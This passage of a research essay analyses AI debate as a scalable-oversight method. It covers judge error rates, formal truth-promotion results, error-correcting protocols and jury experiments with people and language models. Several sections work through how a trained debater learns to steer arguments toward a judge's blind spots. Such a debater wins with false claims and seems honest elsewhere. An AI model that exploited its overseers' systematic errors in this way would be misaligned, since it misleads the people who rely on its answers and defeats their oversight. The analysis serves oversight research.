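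Neither method helps if the critic hasn't found the flaw. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which contractors tried to pick the working program from a pair, one of which had failed its tests. They had 20 minutes, could not run the code, and could read a model's critiques of both programs. The critiques did little to help them choose correctly, because the critics couldn't find the bugs on these hard problems. The models are now old, but a newer critic will have the same difficulty with problems near the limit of its ability.

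The judge must also be able to confirm the better wording, and must actually do so. In the third row of the table, Bob has an argument that anyone could check, but the judge doesn't do the multiplication and slightly prefers the factorisation. Bob uses the better argument a little more at first, because he is giving up the theorem and conceding less, but then uses it less and less. *When does debate help a weak judge?* sets the same condition, that judges should treat a critique as something to verify. The story debates largely met this condition for quotations, because software checked them.

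Finally, a good refutation has to win more often than the false arguments that compete with it. In the last row, it wins four debates out of five and training still drops it. The clearest real case of such a competitor is the unrestricted DeepMind critic, which won on almost every problem by writing at length, so no correct refutation could have earned much more reward than its critiques did.

Developers can change this comparison without making Bob's refutations more persuasive. If Alice could reply that 7 × 186 is 1302, the false factorisation might win only 30% of the time. Bob's original theorem would still win 35% of the time, so it would be the better choice even though most lay judges would still reject it.

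## What missed refutations do to the argument that honesty wins

If a false critique wins more often than any correct refutation Bob can give, honesty is not his best strategy with that judge. The claim that honesty wins debates depends on four premises:

1. Every false claim has a correct refutation that fits into a debate.
2. The opponent can find it.
3. The judge recognises it as correct, and doesn't mistake a spurious critique of a true claim for a correct one.
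4. The judge then rules for the debater who gave it.

If these hold without exception, lying to a capable opponent always loses.

Some false claims can't be refuted. If someone says that an even number of birds were alive at noon yesterday, they may be wrong, but nobody could show it. An opponent can still point out that the speaker has no grounds for the claim. The second premise fails for obfuscated arguments, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Bob give probabilities instead of locating the flaw. The fourth premise fails when the judge considers only final answers and Bob has refuted a bad reason for a correct answer.

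The third premise is that the judge always recognises a correct refutation, and no real judge does. Even if a judge usually recognises correct refutations, it doesn't follow that honesty usually wins, because the debaters, not chance, pick the question that decides each debate.

### A judge who is wrong about one number in a hundred

The prime-counting debate can also be run on the numbers from 1 to 100, which include 25 primes. The judge tests a number by dividing it by 2, 3 and 5, and also knows the multiplication tables up to 12, which rule out 49 and 77. The judge's only mistake is 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13, so the judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers.

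Alice says there are 26 primes, with 15 in the lower half, which is correct, and 11 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half, so Alice splits it in two. They repeat this, with Alice always putting the extra prime in the part that contains 91 and Bob correctly challenging that part each time. At the end, Alice says that 91 is prime, and the judge agrees with her.

Alice wins every debate by choosing where to put her extra prime, but she would have won one in 75 if she had put it on a random non-prime.

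Telling the truth doesn't work with this judge either. If Alice gives the correct total, 25, and splits it honestly, a dishonest Bob can keep challenging the part that contains 91 until she has to say that 91 isn't prime. The judge then rules against her. With best play on both sides, the debate ends at 26, the total the judge would reach by testing all hundred numbers, even though the judge is right about 99 of them.

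Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, describes debate in a forum comment as a fast way to evaluate a computation that is too large to carry out in full. On this view, one must first ask whether the full computation would give safe answers, even if it were changed slightly, and then whether training for debate reproduces it. A systematic human bias can corrupt the full computation independently of the debate's rules.

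Bob still has some protection, because Alice can only win with a lie that relies on the judge's mistake about 91. If she says 27, she needs two false primes, and Bob can challenge the one that isn't 91. If she says 24, she has to deny a real prime, and the judge gets all of those right. Bob would also do better if the rules let him write "91 = 7 × 13", since this judge could probably check that. The mistakes that matter most are those that no such short explanation can correct.

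Alice doesn't have to know about 91 in advance. Suppose she always claims 26 and at first picks the extra prime at random from the 75 non-primes. If only 91 wins, the update rule used earlier, with a step size of 1, will have her choosing 91 about 99% of the time after nine steps. In real training, about one in ten groups of eight samples would include 91 at the start, so she would soon find it.

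On most subjects Alice has no list of numbers to choose from, but she can try different arguments for the same false claim. If each argument ends on an unrelated question and the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, 69 arguments give her an even chance that at least one will work, and 300 give her a 95% chance. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk given at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) makes the general point that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

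Honesty could still win most debates. This judge makes no mistakes on the numbers from 1 to 50, so Alice does best there by telling the truth. A debater might therefore learn to be honest except where the judge has a blind spot, and an experimenter who tested it on a broad range of questions would see what looked like an honest system with a small error rate.

### Patience, bias and the formal model

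Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this problem mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal strategy leads to the right answer, and they ask for which questions this is true.

In their main model, "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about some quantity f that depends on them. In the 2018 digit experiment, the features were pixels. Each debater gives an answer, *a₁* or *a₂*, and they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature because the judge could check it. The judge then forms an estimate of f, written f̂, and the first debater's payoff is

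u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

A debater gains by being closer to the judge's final estimate than the opponent is, whether or not the estimate is true.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, since either debater alone can reveal all of them. This guarantee disappears if the answer depends on N + 1 features. The error can then be as large as possible, and it averages one half on some questions.

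Suppose the question is whether all ten valves in a plant are closed. They are, but the judge initially thinks each valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and each debater may reveal only five features of the plant. The honest debater shows five closed valves, while the dishonest debater describes irrelevant details such as the paintwork. The judge still doesn't know the state of the other five valves, and so puts the probability that all ten are closed at 1/32, or about 3%. Kovařík and Carey call this kind of question unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

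This judge makes no mistake about any valve but ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. A more suspicious judge would notice that the other debater never pointed to an open valve and conclude that there probably wasn't one.

A dishonest debater can also use up the turns the honest debater needs for the main argument. In another construction, the dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to ruin the honest case, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing a second fact that repairs it. The honest debater may run out of turns and lose, even though every refutation is correct and the judge accepts them all. In a harder version, the honest debater has to spend several turns on each objection.

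On other questions, the verdict depends on who speaks last. If the debaters argue about whether the number of open valves is odd or even, and the judge expects almost all of them to be closed, each newly revealed open valve reverses the judge's confident opinion. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this as a test. If changing the order of speakers changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Nobody has to know the right answer to run the test. But it wouldn't detect the mistake of the judge who thinks 91 is prime, because that judge would prefer a total of 26 to 25 whoever spoke first.

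The paper leaves biased judges to future work, but suggests modelling one as a judge who starts with the wrong probabilities. Its result for independent pieces of evidence, where each argument multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, shows when such a bias matters. Suppose the judge starts at 10 to 1 against the truth, each honest argument triples the odds in its favour, and each dishonest argument halves them. Each round then multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.5, so the judge favours the truth after six rounds.

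If the judge instead starts with even odds but overrates the dishonest debater's arguments, so that each one divides the odds by four rather than two, the odds fall by a quarter each round. After six rounds they are about 6 to 1 against the truth, and after twelve about 32 to 1. More debate corrects a bad starting belief but compounds errors in how the judge weighs arguments, as long as the dishonest debater keeps finding arguments that the judge overrates.

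*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a test of weak judges with debaters of varying strength, using images as the 2018 experiment did. A fixed judge was fooled more often as a single adviser became more capable, but not as two debaters did. However, debate barely did better than averaging the same judge's guesses over random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mostly to limit reward hacking, and the mechanism in the theoretical argument seemed to contribute little. When the judges were trained too, debate was about as accurate as a single adviser.

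### What the safety case assumes

In the safety case mentioned earlier, Buhl and colleagues state what else has to be true for debate to make a system safe. Their case covers an AI system that does alignment research inside the company that built it and isn't extremely superhuman. They assume that a few mistakes would be acceptable in this setting and that training continues while the system is in use. They also need good human input and some guarantee that the debaters don't avoid exploring certain strategies during training.

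Allowing for a few mistakes helps if the judge's errors are scattered at random. It helps much less if the system has learned where the judge errs, because it can then put its false results there. The number of mistakes would then depend on how often the system tries to deceive, and the judge's average error rate would be a poor predictor of it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) identifies systematic human error as a weak point of this safety case.

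### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Some remedies help the judge without removing the errors. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge, but the judge's verdicts still got worse as training continued. Irving's post proposes a protocol meant to work even if some of the judge's answers are wrong and nobody knows which.

It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions drawn from some distribution. Alice tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions, and whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a marked question, he may replace it with any answer he likes.

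In the debate about primes up to 100, let ε be 1%. Bob can mark 91 and change the judge's answer to "not prime", so Alice loses with her total of 26. In general, if the assumption about ε is true, Bob has enough marks to correct all the judge's errors. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

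The drawback is that Bob can also mark questions the judge got right. He doesn't need to do this to defeat the true total of 25, since the judge's own answers add up to 26. Alice can't win with any exact total. Changing one of the judge's answers can only move the count to 25 or 27, so she can still win with "between 25 and 27" or "fewer than 30". She can win only with true claims, because Bob could have changed the judge's answers to the correct ones, but many true claims still lose.

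The protocol shares this problem with prover-estimator debate, which also rejects true claims when the argument for them is too fragile. Li and colleagues offer a way to admit more fragile arguments, but their protocol catches a wrong answer with probability 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive its conclusion is to changes in the steps. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, it catches a wrong answer once in 1,024 debates. They also define a wrong answer relative to the judge's own answers at the bottom of the argument, so their protocol would accept 26.

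### Which questions ε is about

A 1% limit on the judge's errors has to specify which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from the questions on which trained debaters end up. In the prime example, the judge is wrong about 1% of the numbers from 1 to 100 and about 100% of the numbers on which a well-trained Alice ends her debates. Researchers can always see which questions trained debaters reach, but they would still have to make an assumption about how often the judge is right on them.

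Bob's rule is also far too large to write down, since it has to cover every question that might come up. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the main question. During the debate, anyone who wants to know whether a question is marked asks Cliff, who returns to his saved state after each answer so that earlier questions can't influence him. To check that he doesn't mark too many questions, the researchers ask him about a random sample. But Cliff may need to have worked out a great deal in advance. And if the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can correct only the errors he can describe efficiently.

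In a comment under Irving's post, Wei Dai objected that nobody can count the judge's errors the way they can count how often Cliff marks a question. Debate is meant for questions whose right answers nobody knows, so there is nothing to compare the judge's answers with, and no experiment can verify ε.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with more time, and can use those answers to roughly estimate ε if they know the distribution of questions. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. He acknowledged that this method chooses ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

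The experts' answers help only if the experts don't share the judge's blind spot and the questions they study resemble those the debaters will choose. The second method has a more serious problem. If the true error rate is 2% but useful work stops once ε reaches 1%, developers will choose an ε below 1%, and Bob won't be able to correct all the errors. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that people's judgements affect every stage of alignment training and that researchers have examined them remarkably little. Measuring where people err would at least let developers estimate ε for some kinds of question instead of guessing it.

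Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough to win. Suppose the judge can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark all of them and rewrite the answers. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge's help. Dai wasn't sure how well this analogy fits debates with human judges. It fits best when an argument depends on a small, specialised set of facts, and worst when many kinds of evidence support the same conclusion.

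### Juries

Another proposal is to use several judges, which Voudouris calls debate-by-jury in his talk. He says this helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining votes can amplify a bias the jurors share. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, makes the argument in more detail. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, suggests diverse juries as a partial remedy, and calls on others to find solutions.

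The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews the results that followed. If three jurors each err with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

When p is 1%, the majority is wrong on 0.03% of questions, or about one in 3,400. But a debater who can steer the debate needs only one such question, so the number of them matters more than the rate. Suppose Alice can end a debate on any of a million questions. The next table shows how many of these the majority gets wrong in two cases, one where the jurors' errors are independent and one where a tenth of each juror's errors are shared by all of them.

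| Jurors | All errors independent | One error in ten shared by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 1,242 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

With three independent jurors, Alice still has about 300 ways to win with a lie, and with seven she probably has none. So even a small jury can defeat steering completely if its members' errors are independent. But if all the jurors share even a tenth of their errors, Alice still has about 1,000 ways to win with a lie, however many jurors there are.

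People are likely to make the same errors. For example, anyone who learned the multiplication tables up to 12 and checks only small divisors will mistake 91 for a prime. A bigger jury does worse on a question that most jurors get wrong, for the same reason that a majority vote made Bob's theorem lose more often with the lay judge.

The shared part is large for current models, as the correlated votes described earlier suggest. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of whether answers are correct, gives a formula for the variance of the average error among K judges:

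(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (not the sensitivity measure used above). When ρ is 0, the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. When ρ is 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges can reduce it by only a fifth. The best single judge in the study was right 89.55% of the time, compared with 89.61% for the best of ten three-judge panels and 88.82% for the worst. Choosing models whose errors differ might help more, but this requires knowing which items each model gets wrong, which nobody knows in real use.

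### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues tested juries in the experiment on little-known technologies described earlier. They compared voting with deliberation, in which judges discuss the debate after reading it. For people, they produced the voting results by grouping existing individual answers rather than running a separate experiment.

| Panel | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
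|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from a pool of five models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The voting rows count group decisions, and the discussion rows count individual judges.

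The 19-point gain from human voting is statistically significant (p = 0.028), and weighting votes by confidence gave a similar gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. But most of the gain comes from reading the debate. Among all the people in the two groups whose answers went into the votes, a little under half were right before the debate and about 61% after it. A majority vote exaggerates whichever side is ahead, so it lowers the score of a group that is mostly wrong and raises the score of one that is mostly right. For groups of three independent voters, these individual rates would give a rise from about 46% to about 67%, which is close to the observed rise. The result doesn't show that voting protects people from an error most of them share, and the low starting figure is an example of voting making such an error worse.

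Discussing the debate barely changed people's accuracy. Reading it had raised their accuracy by 11 points, though this rise wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

No method significantly improved the single-model panels, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. The design partly explains this. The researchers assigned each judge a belief, giving the majority the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. Since Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept its assigned belief, the vote was bound to be right about half the time. This shows fairly directly that voting preserves a shared error, but the researchers introduced that error by assigning the beliefs.

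When panels of three copies of one model had to reach agreement through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than judges in the majority, and those with the right answer changed more often than those with the wrong one. When agreement wasn't required, 25.8% of judges who were alone with the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those alone with the wrong answer corrected it. The judges with the right answer had also reported more confidence. So a judge convinced by a correct refutation can still abandon it during discussion.

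In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, by contrast, 27.8% of those in a wrong minority changed to the right answer, and only 11.1% of those in a right minority changed to the wrong one. Accuracy fell by three points during the debate, which wasn't a significant change, then rose by six during the discussion (p = 0.006), so the judges finished three points above where they started. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds in their prompts, so the benefit may not come from using different models. They didn't test voting with mixed panels, which is the case the jury theorems describe.

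The experiment also doesn't test steering, because its debaters defended claims that the researchers had assigned and couldn't look for a subject on which the whole panel was wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata think it is crucial to consider the worst claims a debater could reach. Two panels could score the same on assigned claims even if one was wrong as a whole on many subjects and the other on none. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train debaters against each panel and see what they learn to argue.
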